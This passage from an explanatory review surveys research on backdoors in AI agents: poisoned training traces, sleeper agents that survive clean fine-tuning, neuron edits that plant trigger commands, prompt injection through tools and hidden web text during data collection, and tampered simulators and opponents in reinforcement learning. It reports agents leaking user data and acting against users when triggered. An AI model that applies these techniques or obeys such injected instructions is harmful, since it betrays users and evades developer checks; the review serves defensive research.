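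Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For this reason, they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Their experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents are enough to put a backdoor in a finished product.

### Starting models that already contain a backdoor

A developer who checks every training trace can still get a backdoor from the base model. Because few organisations can afford to train a large model, many build on the same ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that this favours the attacker, since compromising one popular model can affect many downstream users.

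Boisvert and colleagues tested whether the developer's own training would remove such a backdoor. They fine-tuned models they had heavily poisoned on entirely clean data. Altered examples had made up 50% of the original training data for the shop and 25% for the web. For the shop, the clean data consisted of 70 airline examples and 930, 1,930 or 4,930 general examples of tool use, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% in every case. For the web, the clean data came from the same collection as the original training data, without the altered copies. This should favour the defender, because the model relearns the correct action on familiar pages, but the attack success rate remained at 100%. Task success improved at first in both settings, so the training appeared to work by the measures easily available to the developer.

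The reason is much the same as before. The clean examples do not contain the trigger, so no training step penalises the model's response to it. The backdoor can still weaken as a side effect, because any training changes the weights that all behaviours share.

The shop test may have changed the models too little to show whether clean training removes the backdoor. Even the largest clean set gave only about 300 weight updates, at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, at the higher learning rate. The backdoor still worked every time, although they used at most 1,000 examples. It would be useful to test a backdoor planted with 100 traces instead of thousands, because the heavily poisoned models had far more opportunity to learn it.

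Souly and colleagues saw more decay when they continued to train their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the altered examples, and one backdoor that weakened faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule. Long clean training may therefore remove some backdoors, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether it has.

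Evidence from chat models suggests that backdoors can persist through further training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoored language models resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Researchers also call such models "sleeper agents", according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

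Many developers now use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, but Boisvert and colleagues did not add it to their pipeline. They expect it would not help against the backdoor and might strengthen it. If the practice tasks never contain the trigger, the agent never leaks data during training, so the reward cannot discourage leaking. If a task does contain the trigger, a run that leaks data can still earn the full reward, and the update then reinforces the leak as well. This argument is convincing if the grader checks only the final result. A grader that examined each step could penalise the leak, but only in tasks where the trigger appeared.

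### Backdoors without poisoned data

The attacks described so far teach the model its hidden behaviour through examples, but an attacker who can change the training software or the finished weights may not need examples. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) built two attacks of this second kind for agents that learn to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. They argue that most earlier attacks on such agents assumed full access to the training process, which few attackers would have.

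Their first attack, TrojanentRL, exploits a component of the learning system, and the backdoor survives even when the developer retrains the whole model. Discarding the weights and starting again does not help if the fault lies in a component that the developer reuses. The package compromises of 2026 were similar, in that cleaning one machine did not help if the next build installed the same package.

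Their second attack, InfrectroRL, changes the model after training and needs no training, validation or test data. Across six Atari games, both attacks performed about as well as the best attacks that poison training, and InfrectroRL also evaded two leading defences. Atari agents are far simpler than a customer-service assistant, so the results do not show that the same methods work on large language models.

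In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* demonstrated on language models that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe the method, which they call Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. A neuron is a small calculation inside the model, and its weights determine when it becomes active and how it influences the next token. Some neurons are dormant, which means that removing them would hardly change the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they stay almost inactive on ordinary input. When the trigger appears, each one forces a particular token, and together they write out a short command.

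Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model built for command-line work by editing seven of its more than 12,000 neurons. They set the new weights using 23 recorded runs and a few hundred small adjustments, without retraining the model. The backdoor's command appeared in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger, and they did not observe it in any run without the trigger.

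The larger Qwen3.6 27B was harder to attack. With six edited neurons and 23 recorded runs, the success rate was 51.0%, and it took about 2,400 runs to raise this to 83.7%. Zeng and colleagues call this model "equally vulnerable", which overstates their result. The edited model performed close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks, so ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed it. One edit also worked in an agent format not used to prepare it, though the agent produced the exact command only 40% of the time.

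Each token takes about one neuron, so the command has to be short, but a short command can download and run a longer program. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an edited agent was asked to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, then encountered an ordinary error message and told the computer to fetch and run an outside program. The consequences depend on the agent's permissions. An assistant that can only look up and change orders could not run such a program, while a coding agent with access to passwords could give the attacker control of its user's account.

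The attacker must be able to write to the model's files. This is easy on public sites, where an attacker can publish a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model, and many people download such versions from somebody other than the original developer. Changing a company's private model takes an insider or an intruder. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems as ways in, and the malware in the LiteLLM packages collected credentials that could open some of these. An intruder could also make the change after the developer's last test, when no further training will dilute it.

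Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the company Exabeam, who thinks the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". His objection is reasonable for models that a company trains and stores itself, because an intruder who can overwrite their weights can usually do a lot of other damage. It is weaker for models from public sites, where users download the files themselves. Unlike poisoned traces, such an edit also makes a large change to a few weights, which a user can find by comparing the file with the original if the original is available.

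## Web pages and tools that mislead the agent collecting the data

An attacker who cannot access the developer's files or sell the developer traces may still control something the teacher reads. Developers who record their own traces have a teacher use websites and tools, some of which other people own. If a web page or a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction and the teacher follows it, the teacher itself produces the malicious example. Boisvert and colleagues tested this attack, trace-collection poisoning, on the shop assistant and the web agent.

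### From an instruction to a training example

Suppose the shop's developer connects the teacher to an outside tool that logs compliance checks, and an attacker controls this tool. One run might go like this:

1. A simulated customer asks to exchange a lamp. The teacher looks up her record and calls the logging tool.
2. The tool returns its usual answer along with an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. Boisvert and colleagues write this observation as o† = (o, t, j), where o is the normal content, t is the trigger and j is the injected instruction.
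3. The teacher takes the instruction for part of the shop's procedure and sends the details, which is the malicious action a†. It then completes the exchange.
4. The grader finds the right lamp in the database and gives a reward of 1.
5. The developer keeps the run. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the student assigns to a† after o†, just as it does for every other recorded action.

The attacker picks j so that the teacher will very probably comply. The teacher's weights never change, so a developer who examined the teacher would find a normal model that behaves well everywhere else. The attacker needs the altered tool only while the developer is collecting traces. If the attacker restores the tool afterwards, the only evidence left is in the traces.

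In *on-policy distillation*, a student model produces its own answers and a teacher model corrects them as they appear. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a teacher containing a backdoor, which the student picks up through the corrections. Replacing the teacher would solve that problem, but it might not help against a compromised tool, because the new teacher would read the same malicious instruction from the tool. The harms the paper lists are also changes in what the student writes, such as its preferences or style, rather than actions like leaking data.

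### The compromised tool and the altered pages

In the shop experiment, the attacker controlled a compliance-logging tool like the one above. Its output presented the leak as a required compliance step and included a request to carry on normally afterwards. The attack affected 200 of the 4,000 traces, or 5%. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on all 4,000 traces and tested it on the same 115 retail tasks they used for direct poisoning.

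For the web agent, the researchers used DoomArena, a framework for testing agents against attacks, to add a hidden element to pages while the teacher was browsing. The agent reads a page as a text outline, so it can see elements that are invisible on screen. The hidden text falsely required AI agents to register their goal at another address before using the page. A teacher that followed this instruction sent its goal to the attacker and went on browsing. This produced 1,242 malicious examples among about 54,000 (2.3%). The student was Llama 3.1 8B.

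A teacher that believed either text had a reason to comply, because the extra call would seem like a way to complete the user's task. This probably made the texts more effective than an instruction that openly worked against the user, though Boisvert and colleagues did not set out to compare the two kinds.

### Why the filters kept the malicious runs

The shop's filter kept only runs that earned the reward, and a leak does not affect the reward. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin explain in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that the agent still completes its main task, so the pipeline records the malicious step as valid training data.

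The web experiment had no such grader. Boisvert and colleagues followed the method of NNetNav, an earlier project that trains web agents without human demonstrations. Writing tasks and demonstrating them by hand is slow, so the method lets a model browse first and works out afterwards what the browsing was good for. It has two main steps after the browsing:

- **Goal relabelling.** A language model reads the finished run and writes a goal that fits what the agent did. An agent that set out to find a shop's refund policy and ended on the page about delivery times becomes an example of how to find delivery times.
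- **Quality judging.** A model scores how well the run achieves its new goal, and the developer keeps the runs that score well.

The malicious runs passed both the relabelling step and the judge. The agent had reached a sensible page by sensible steps, so the relabelling model could describe the run with an ordinary goal. The judge then found that the agent had achieved that goal, despite one extra call in the middle of the run.

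A stricter judge that checks whether the user wanted each action would have difficulty with relabelled data, because no user made the request. The relabelling model derives the goal from the run, so if it mentioned registration, the leak would become part of the task. Unnecessary steps are not suspicious by themselves, since agents that explore freely make many useless clicks. A judge that reads the pages as well as the actions also reads the attacker's explanation for the call, and could be misled by it.

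### Results before and after fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues also gave the injected text to each student before fine-tuning, to see how often it would obey without any poisoned training.

| | Shop (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Web (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the training data | 5% | 2.3% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |
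| Obeyed the injected text before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Obeyed the injected text after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |

As with direct poisoning, most of the shop agent's gain in task success came from ordinary training, since the same model reached 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean traces. The attack did not visibly reduce the shop agent's task success.

Misleading the teacher agent that collects the data may even have reduced task completion less than direct poisoning did. With direct poisoning, the same model with the same 5% of malicious traces completed 35.4% of the tasks. The reason may be that a person or program had edited those traces, whereas a teacher that follows a planted instruction produces a complete and consistent run. This is a guess, because the gap is only a little larger than chance could explain and the earlier figures did not fall steadily as the share of poison rose.

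The web student could hardly do any web tasks before fine-tuning, yet it obeyed the attacker two times in five. Obeying took only a single call, which the injected text spelled out, while a WebArena task takes many correct steps. An agent that is bad at web tasks can therefore still carry out an attacker's instructions.

### The objection that this is only prompt injection

A sceptic could say that the attack adds little. Someone who can put instructions on a page can put them there again when the finished agent visits, and some agents will obey without any special training. On this view, the experiment measured ordinary prompt injection, and the attacker had no need to go through the training data.

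The student obeyed the same text in 17% of shop runs before fine-tuning and in all of them afterward. Something about the training therefore made the attack far more reliable for an attacker who wants customer data.

The comparison leaves out a student fine-tuned on clean traces and then given the injected text. Clean training might raise obedience by itself, because it makes a model better at producing valid tool calls, including malicious ones. In the shop, this probably explains little of the rise. If obedience had grown only in proportion to task success under clean training, from 22.6% to 41.7%, then 17% would have become about 31%. The same estimate isn't possible for the web agent, because the model went from almost never completing a task to completing one in six. Some of its rise in obedience from 41% to 91.7% could be due to competence. Clean training could also lower obedience,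 if the traces taught the student to stick to its task.

The larger gap is that the test used the injected text itself as the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues define an attack in which the page contains a harmless-looking trigger t and an instruction j during collection, and the backdoor should later respond to t. That would be a serious threat, because a scanner would find nothing suspicious in t, and t would not affect an agent that had never seen the poisoned traces. Because the test left the instructions in place, it shows only that the student has learned to follow those instructions very readily.

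The harmless passage t might not trigger a leak on its own. The web text ended with t, which had been enough by itself in the direct poisoning experiment. In that experiment, though, t was the only difference between a page where the agent should leak and a page where it should not. Here t always appeared together with the instruction. The untrained model already leaned towards obeying the instruction, so training could strengthen that tendency without teaching the model to respond to t. Showing the trained student t alone would be an easy way to settle this.

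It is also unclear how general the student's new obedience is. If the student follows any instruction in a tool's output, other attackers can exploit it too, but a standard prompt-injection test before and after fine-tuning would probably reveal the change. If it obeys only text that closely resembles the attacker's, it would pass such a test, and the behavior would be much closer to a backdoor in the usual sense.

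The distinction between t and j matters for how developers clean their data. If a developer deletes any text in the recorded pages that looks like an instruction to an AI but keeps the rest of the trace, the leak remains in the data, next to whatever harmless text surrounded the instruction. The student can no longer connect the leak with the instruction and has to connect it with something else on the page, as in direct poisoning. Dropping the whole trace is safer.

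### What the attack depends on

The attack needs three things to happen in the same run: the teacher has to meet the instruction, obey it, and finish with a run that the developer keeps. The number of malicious traces is then

> n = N × m × q × k

where N is the number of runs, m is the share that meet the instruction, q is the share of those in which the teacher obeys, and k is the share of the obeying runs that pass the filter. For the shop's clean traces, the teacher made 5,000 attempts and 4,000 of them succeeded, so k would be about 0.8 if obeying does not affect the outcome. To get 100 malicious traces, roughly what direct poisoning needed in the shop, m × q would have to be 2.5%. If every run used the compromised tool, a teacher that obeyed once in forty times would be enough by this count.

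How easily the teacher meets the instruction depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who owns a few ordinary websites reaches the teacher only if it visits them, which is why Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker with a large pool of sites. An attacker who controls a tool is better placed, because the developer has chosen to connect it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a study of twelve widely used agent frameworks, assumes an attacker who only publishes a tool server that the victim installs. Such an attacker can change the tool's answers and its description, which the agent's software fetches along with the list of available tools. An instruction in the description could therefore reach the teacher even in runs where it never calls the tool.

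The study also cites a survey of 7,973 remote tool servers, 40.55% of which had no authentication. This is a sign of poor security, but the figure does not measure how many tools a stranger could alter, because access to a server does not necessarily include permission to change its tools.

Multiplying the shares makes the attack look easier than it is when the teacher obeys only some of the time. In direct poisoning, the attacker ensures that the malicious action always follows the trigger. A teacher that obeys in 10% of cases also produces traces in which the normal action follows the same text, and those traces are evidence against the backdoor. A student that cannot tell in advance which runs will contain the malicious action minimizes its training error by giving that action a probability of 10%. It will then take the action in about one run in ten if it samples, and never if it always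 picks the most probable action. The thresholds from direct poisoning therefore do not carry over to a teacher that often resists, because 100 malicious traces have much less effect when 900 others contradict them.

The filter can undo some of this protection. Suppose 1,000 runs encounter the instruction. The teacher obeys it and finishes the task in 100, ignores it and finishes the task in 300, and becomes suspicious and stops in 600. A developer who keeps only finished runs discards the 600 most cautious ones, which raises the share with a leak from 10% to 25%. The web text may have had this effect because it claimed that the page would stay closed to unregistered agents. A teacher that believed the claim but refused to register might have given up.

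Developers can use the same mechanism for defence. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) inserts synthetic injections into the observations of clean expert traces and leaves the correct actions unchanged. The injected tasks are ones the agent's tools could carry out, and they can appear at any step, so that the student does not learn to be careful only at certain points. The student learns to continue with the user's task after reading such text. In the notation above, it sees o† followed by the normal action, which is the example that a half-resistant teacher supplies by accident.

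### Teachers that resist injection

Boisvert and colleagues recorded their clean shop traces with Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, and presented the work at a conference in May 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with a stronger teacher since. Any estimate of how well the attack would work against such a teacher therefore has to come from general research on prompt injection, where the relevant quantity is q, the teacher's obedience.

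*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites a benchmark, WASP, on which attacks against mainstream web agents succeeded between 16% and 86% of the time. A teacher near the top of this range would produce mostly malicious traces wherever it met the instruction, while one near the bottom would produce mostly counterexamples. A developer could learn a good deal about the risk by measuring q for a candidate teacher before collecting data. The cited range does not show how often attacks succeed against the strongest models of late 2026.

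Training can lower q, but the result depends on the attacks it uses. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) write in *AdvSim2Real* that current defences fine-tune an agent on a fixed set of injections, and that attackers who adapt to the trained model get past them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent in a simulated web, on tasks that grew harder, alongside an opponent that kept generating new injections. They then tested the agent on 150 web tasks under attack by a strong model it had never trained against, and its completion rate was 33.6% higher than the untrained version's.

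Task completion is an incomplete measure of a teacher's suitability for trace collection. The teacher that Boisvert and colleagues misled completed its tasks but leaked data along the way. A developer choosing a teacher would need to know how often it carries out the injected action, whether or not it also finishes the task. The attacker learns this automatically because every successful leak arrives at the attacker's server. Someone who controls a tool for several weeks of data collection could use that information to adapt the attack, although the developer could find the same outgoing requests in its network records.

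A teacher cannot ignore every instruction it reads. *RAISED* (2026) notes that tool outputs may contain legitimate ones, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that refused would fail the task, and a filter for successful runs would discard its traces. Developers who choose teachers by success rate therefore have some reason to prefer ones that follow instructions in pages and tool outputs. A requirement to keep a compliance log is a particularly hard case, because real business software has similar requirements.

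Some misleading pages contain no instructions. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing-style attacks on web agents, describes earlier work in which deceptive interface design or a false social context steered the agent without explicit instructions. A teacher trained to distrust commands might still fill in a form that looks like a normal step. It is unknown whether a student would learn a usable backdoor from such traces, since the trigger would be a kind of page rather than a piece of text.

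Even if a teacher resisted all of this, an outsider who can publish web pages might have another way to attack the agent that doesn't require a teacher to obey anything. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether text planted on the web can enter a base model's pre-training data, survive all later agent training, and cause the finished agent to take a harmful action. It notes that the closest earlier studies looked only at what chatbots write.

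## Simulators and practice opponents with altered behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses no recorded actions that an attacker could rewrite in advance, so an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to make the malicious action seem rewarding whenever the trigger is present. Researchers first did this by changing the rewards, which requires deep access to the developer's training process. More recent attacks need less access. The author of a simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing any rewards, and so can the supplier of a practice opponent that makes only legal moves. The agents in these experiments are small networks that play video games or steer robots.

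### Attacks that change the reward

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues trained agents to play six Atari games and planted what they believed was the first backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent. At regular intervals, they stamped a small patch onto the corner of the game image. They then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the attacker's target action and to −1 otherwise. In some games, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to plant the backdoor.

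They considered two attackers. One runs a training service that the developer has hired, and can change the images, the rewards and the agent's actions. The other only supplies a tampered environment, through which it controls the images and rewards the agent receives. This second attacker resembles a company that sells ready-made training environments, if those environments also calculate the reward.

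Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 do not always work. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) gives an example with two actions. "Stop" ends the task with no reward, while "go" earns 1 point on every later step, forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, going is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 99 points. If an attacker uses the fixed rewards to train the agent to stop when it sees the trigger, stopping is worth 1 and going is worth −1 + 99 = 98, so the agent still goes. The attacker would need rewards of about ±50 to make it stop.

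Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) show in *SleeperNets* that large bonuses can also make a slow route to the goal more attractive than a fast one, because a longer route passes through more triggered states and collects more bonuses. The agent then does its ordinary task badly, and the developer may notice.

Their own attack, also called SleeperNets, calculates a different reward for each triggered state:

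> altered reward = (1 for the target action, 0 otherwise) − γ × (value of the next state)

The subtraction cancels the rewards that come afterwards. In the example, going now earns 0 − 99 on the triggered step and 99 later, for a total of 0, while stopping earns 1, so the agent does best to stop, whatever the consequences in the real task. A second correction, on the step that leads into the triggered state, keeps the agent's behaviour elsewhere the same. The attacker waits until an episode is over, estimates the value of the next state from the record, and changes the record before the agent learns from it. This requires malicious software on the training machine, but the attack worked in six environments at poisoning rates below 0.05%.

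A reward of −99 stands out in a task whose rewards run from 0 to 1. In the Atari game Q\*bert, which has that range, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and +6. A developer could flag anything outside the normal range without flagging a legitimate reward. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed interval, which removes the attack without anyone noticing it. In the example, after clipping, going is again worth 99 and stopping is worth 1.

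The 2025 paper therefore proposes an attack, Q-Incept, that keeps every reward within the normal range. After an episode, the attacker finds steps where the agent's action led to a high return, adds the trigger to the stored observations, and changes the stored actions to the target action. In the example, a record of going and then earning 99 points becomes a record of seeing the trigger, stopping, and then earning 99 points. The agent learns that stopping when the trigger is present leads to a high return, although it actually went. Q-Incept reached a 100% attack success rate in several environments. The attack resembles the editing of purchased traces, except that the attacker edits data the agent has just produced and so needs access to the training system while it runs.

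An intruder on the training machine may have little reason to plant a backdoor, because they could replace the finished weights instead. A supplier who never enters the developer's systems cannot replace the weights.

### Steering a learner by changing the rules

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out when an attacker can steer a learner by changing either the rewards or the transition rules. The attacker knows the original task and has a target policy π† in mind. The attacker then looks for the smallest change that makes π† better than every other policy by a margin ε:

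> average reward of π† ≥ average reward of π + ε, for every other policy π

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, more than a million, so checking every other policy would take too long. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to compare π† with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. Here there are 30 of these.

An attacker who changes rewards can always succeed, because they can make any action rewarding, but one who changes only the rules sometimes cannot. New rules can only lead the agent to rewards that the task already contains. If every state gave the same reward, for example, no change to the rules would make one policy better than another.

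The attack in this work has no trigger. The agent always follows the target policy, so a developer who tested it on the original task might notice that it performs badly. But Rakhsha and colleagues do mention a setting close to the shop assistant's. They write that for conversational agents, whose state is the conversation history, changing the rules is more natural than changing rewards.

Teaching an agent a backdoor is in one respect easier than teaching it a complete policy. The attacker can add states that the original task does not contain, such as ordinary situations with the trigger visible, and change the rules only in those states. The rest of the task is unchanged, so the agent can still learn to do it well.

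### How the Daze attack works

Rathbun and colleagues used this idea in their 2026 work on simulators. The developer's own code computes the reward, so the simulator's author cannot see or change it, and also doesn't know which task the developer will train for. Their attack, Daze, therefore has to work for nearly any task.

The altered simulator moves the agent between three kinds of state:

- **Normal states.** The simulator works correctly. At each step there is a small probability, the poisoning rate β, that the next observation will contain the trigger.
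- **Triggered states.** The situation is the same as it would have been, but the trigger is visible. If the agent takes the target action, or something close enough to it, the simulator does not execute that action. It shows the agent the same situation without the trigger and lets it choose again. If the agent does anything else, it enters a dazed state.
- **Dazed states.** For several steps, the simulator discards the agent's choices and executes random actions instead. The observations carry a mark, so the agent can learn that these states are bad. Control then returns to the agent.

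The simulator's physics stay accurate throughout, so the robot could really have made every movement, though the agent did not choose all of them. The developer's own reward function gives the robot a low score when it moves at random, and the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to low scores.

The target action has no consequences during training because the simulator never executes it. If the target action is "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating is safe whenever the trigger is in view, which is true in this simulator. A real robot executes the action and drives into whatever is in front of it. Q-Incept uses a similar deception, since its altered records also attach a good outcome to an action the agent never took.

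### A toy calculation

An agent might have four possible actions, one of which earns 1 point per step while the others earn nothing. Once trained, it earns a point on every step. If it ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces its next eight actions with random ones. Each random action has a one in four chance of earning the point, so the eight steps earn 2 points on average instead of 8. The agent therefore loses 6 points on average by ignoring the trigger, or about 5.8 with a discount factor of 0.99, and loses nothing by obeying it.

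A better agent loses more points when dazed, so the pressure to obey the trigger grows as the agent improves. An untrained agent that acts at random would have earned 2 points in those eight steps anyway, so it loses nothing. An agent that picks the right action half of the time would have earned 4, so it loses 2.

The pressure can also be small compared with the total score. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a trigger on 1% of them, an agent that ignored every trigger would lose somewhat under 60 points out of 1,000. A developer could easily mistake that loss for normal variation between training runs, but because it is consistent, the learning algorithm can pick it up.

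Rathbun and colleagues found that longer dazed periods made the attack more successful on a simulated hopping robot. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied a factor that scales the number of random steps. The attack success rate was 40% with a factor of 1, 70% with 4, 92% with 8, and 96% with 16. More frequent triggers did not consistently raise the success rate. With a factor of 8, it was 87% at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, peaked at 94% at 0.5%, and fell to 86% at 2%.

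### The two theorems

Rathbun and colleagues prove two statements about the altered simulator:

1. A policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state.
2. A policy that is optimal in the altered simulator is also optimal in the original task, in all normal states.

By the first theorem, a perfect learner acquires the backdoor. By the second, it also does the developer's task as well as anyone could.

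The proof assumes that choosing actions at random is never part of an optimal policy. More exactly, if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, there must be another policy that beats random choice and has a higher value than the first in every state. The assumption rules out tasks in which the agent's actions make no difference, or in which unpredictable behaviour is the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent. It holds for most tasks that people train robots to do.

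Roughly, the argument compares the altered simulator with a harmless version that has the same marks on the observations but no random actions. The marks don't affect the task, so the best achievable score in the harmless version is the same as in the original task. In the altered simulator, an agent that always obeys the trigger never becomes dazed, so it can reach that same score. An agent that sometimes disobeys will sometimes act at random, which by assumption cannot be optimal, so its score must be lower. The best policy must therefore always obey the trigger. Random actions never affect such a policy, so it also solves the original task.

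Some ordinary tasks break the assumption in a few states. For example, if two equally long paths lead to the goal, the agent's choice at the fork doesn't matter. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the theorems should usually still hold, since the agent will soon reach a state where random actions do hurt its performance.

Both theorems are about optimal policies, which real training only approximates, so experiments are needed to measure how close a real agent comes to optimal. They also require triggered and normal states to be distinct, so an attacker cannot use a trigger that often appears in ordinary work.

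### Results in simulation and on two robots

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three kinds of task. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are standard robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. In these, the target action set every motor to its minimum and made the robot fall over or stop. Four more tasks were Atari games, and the last two, Intersection and Waiter, were built for the study. The table gives averages over five training runs with the learning algorithm PPO.

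| Task | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Benign return with Daze | Benign return, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 1% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 |
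| Intersection (simulated) | 1% | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (simulated) | 1% | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

In the robot tasks, an attack counted as successful if every part of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Benign return stayed near the clean baseline in most tasks and exceeded it in some. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that the random actions act like the disturbances commonly used in training to make agents more robust. The largest relative loss was about 11%, in Waiter, but results there varied so much between training runs that the loss may be due to chance.

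The poisoning rate counts only the triggered steps. Dazed steps made up another 0.12% to 0.23% of training in the Atari games and 0.19% to 2.3% in the robot tasks. In Half Cheetah, for example, the simulator interfered with about 3% of all steps, although the poisoning rate was 1%.

Earlier attacks did much worse than Daze in the MuJoCo tasks, even though they can change rewards. TrojDRL reached between 20.3% and 65.5%, and SleeperNets at most 7.5%. This is a weak comparison, because both were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous control. In the four Atari games, for which the earlier attacks were designed, SleeperNets reached 100% every time, slightly ahead of Daze.

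The learning algorithm made some difference. With TD3, which learns from its own estimate of how good the next state is, Daze succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all three MuJoCo tasks. With DQN on Breakout, its success rate was 74.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, with large differences between training runs, and 90.1% at a poisoning rate of 1%. A simulator's author cannot choose the customer's algorithm, so the backdoor would be less reliable for some customers than for others.

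In the MuJoCo tasks, Rathbun and colleagues used an artificial trigger, adding an extra number to the end of the agent's observation to indicate when a state was triggered or dazed. No attacker could produce that on a real robot, since the robot has no sensor that would report such a number. The results show how well an agent can learn to associate a clear signal with an action, but not whether an attacker could produce a signal that a real robot would recognise.

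Rathbun and colleagues used the two custom tasks to address that question. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot waits for another robot to cross before it drives on. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. Both trained robots use a depth camera. The trigger was an object in front of the camera, and the simulator varied its position and size slightly during training. The researchers then ran the trained policies on physical robots, with a foam object hung from the ceiling as the trigger. The wheeled robot began to stop at the intersection, then drove into the other robot. The larger robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Without the object, both robots completed their tasks.

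Rathbun and colleagues believe that this was the first demonstration of such a backdoor on physical robots. They report no attack success rate for the hardware, only videos and recorded speeds from two runs per task, one with the trigger and one without. They built the simulated rooms to match the real ones closely, with the same size and flat walls all around. The backdoor would be harder to transfer to a messy kitchen or a public road, but so would the robot's ordinary skills. A policy good enough to work in the real world may well keep its backdoor there.

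The attack works only if developers use the altered simulator, and popular engines such as MuJoCo are open to inspection, so an attacker might find it easier to publish an add-on or a package of ready-made tasks than to slip a change into the engine. Existing defences that look for unusual observations need clean training data for comparison, which a developer with a malicious simulator does not have. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators for now.

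### Practice opponents that lose on purpose

Some agents learn by playing against or alongside other agents. A developer training an agent for a competitive game or for driving in traffic may download a ready-made opponent to save time.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) showed in *BACKDOORL* that an opponent's moves can serve as the trigger. The agent normally sees its opponent, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the agent's camera or screen. Activating the backdoor lowered the agent's winning rate by 17 to 37% in four competitive games. But the attacker had to build the agent's policy, so the developer would have to hand over the entire training job.

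Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Fox in the Henhouse*. In their attack, the developer trains the agent on their own machine, with an algorithm and a reward that the attacker never touches. The attacker supplies only the opponent, which sees the game like any player and makes only legal moves.

The opponent combines three parts, all trained beforehand:

- **A strong player.** It won a tournament among ten policies and plays the game properly.
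- **A deliberate loser.** Liu and colleagues trained it to lose as quickly as possible against any opponent, from any position. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's glove, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall.
- **A detector.** This small network works out the other player's last move from changes on the screen. It was right more than 99.5% of the time.

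The strong player is in control most of the time. It occasionally makes the trigger moves, which in most experiments means doing nothing for four steps, and the detector checks what the agent does next. If the agent makes the moves that the attacker wants, the deliberate loser takes over and gives points away until it has lost a set amount. Otherwise, the strong player keeps playing.

The agent earns its extra points under the rules of the game, so neither a check for rewards outside the normal range nor a comparison of the rewards with the score would find anything wrong. Unlike Daze, which leaves the agent worse off when it disobeys, this opponent lets the agent gain points by obeying. If the attacker supplies a teammate instead of an opponent, the method is reversed, and the teammate plays badly after the agent fails to respond.

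The paper's summary gives a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% drop in the agent's returns, with 3% of the data corrupted. The detailed results are more mixed. The table shows agents trained with PPO, some with a network that sees the last ten frames and others with an added memory of earlier frames.

| Game | Network | Triggers that worked | Return without triggers | Return with triggers on 30% of steps |
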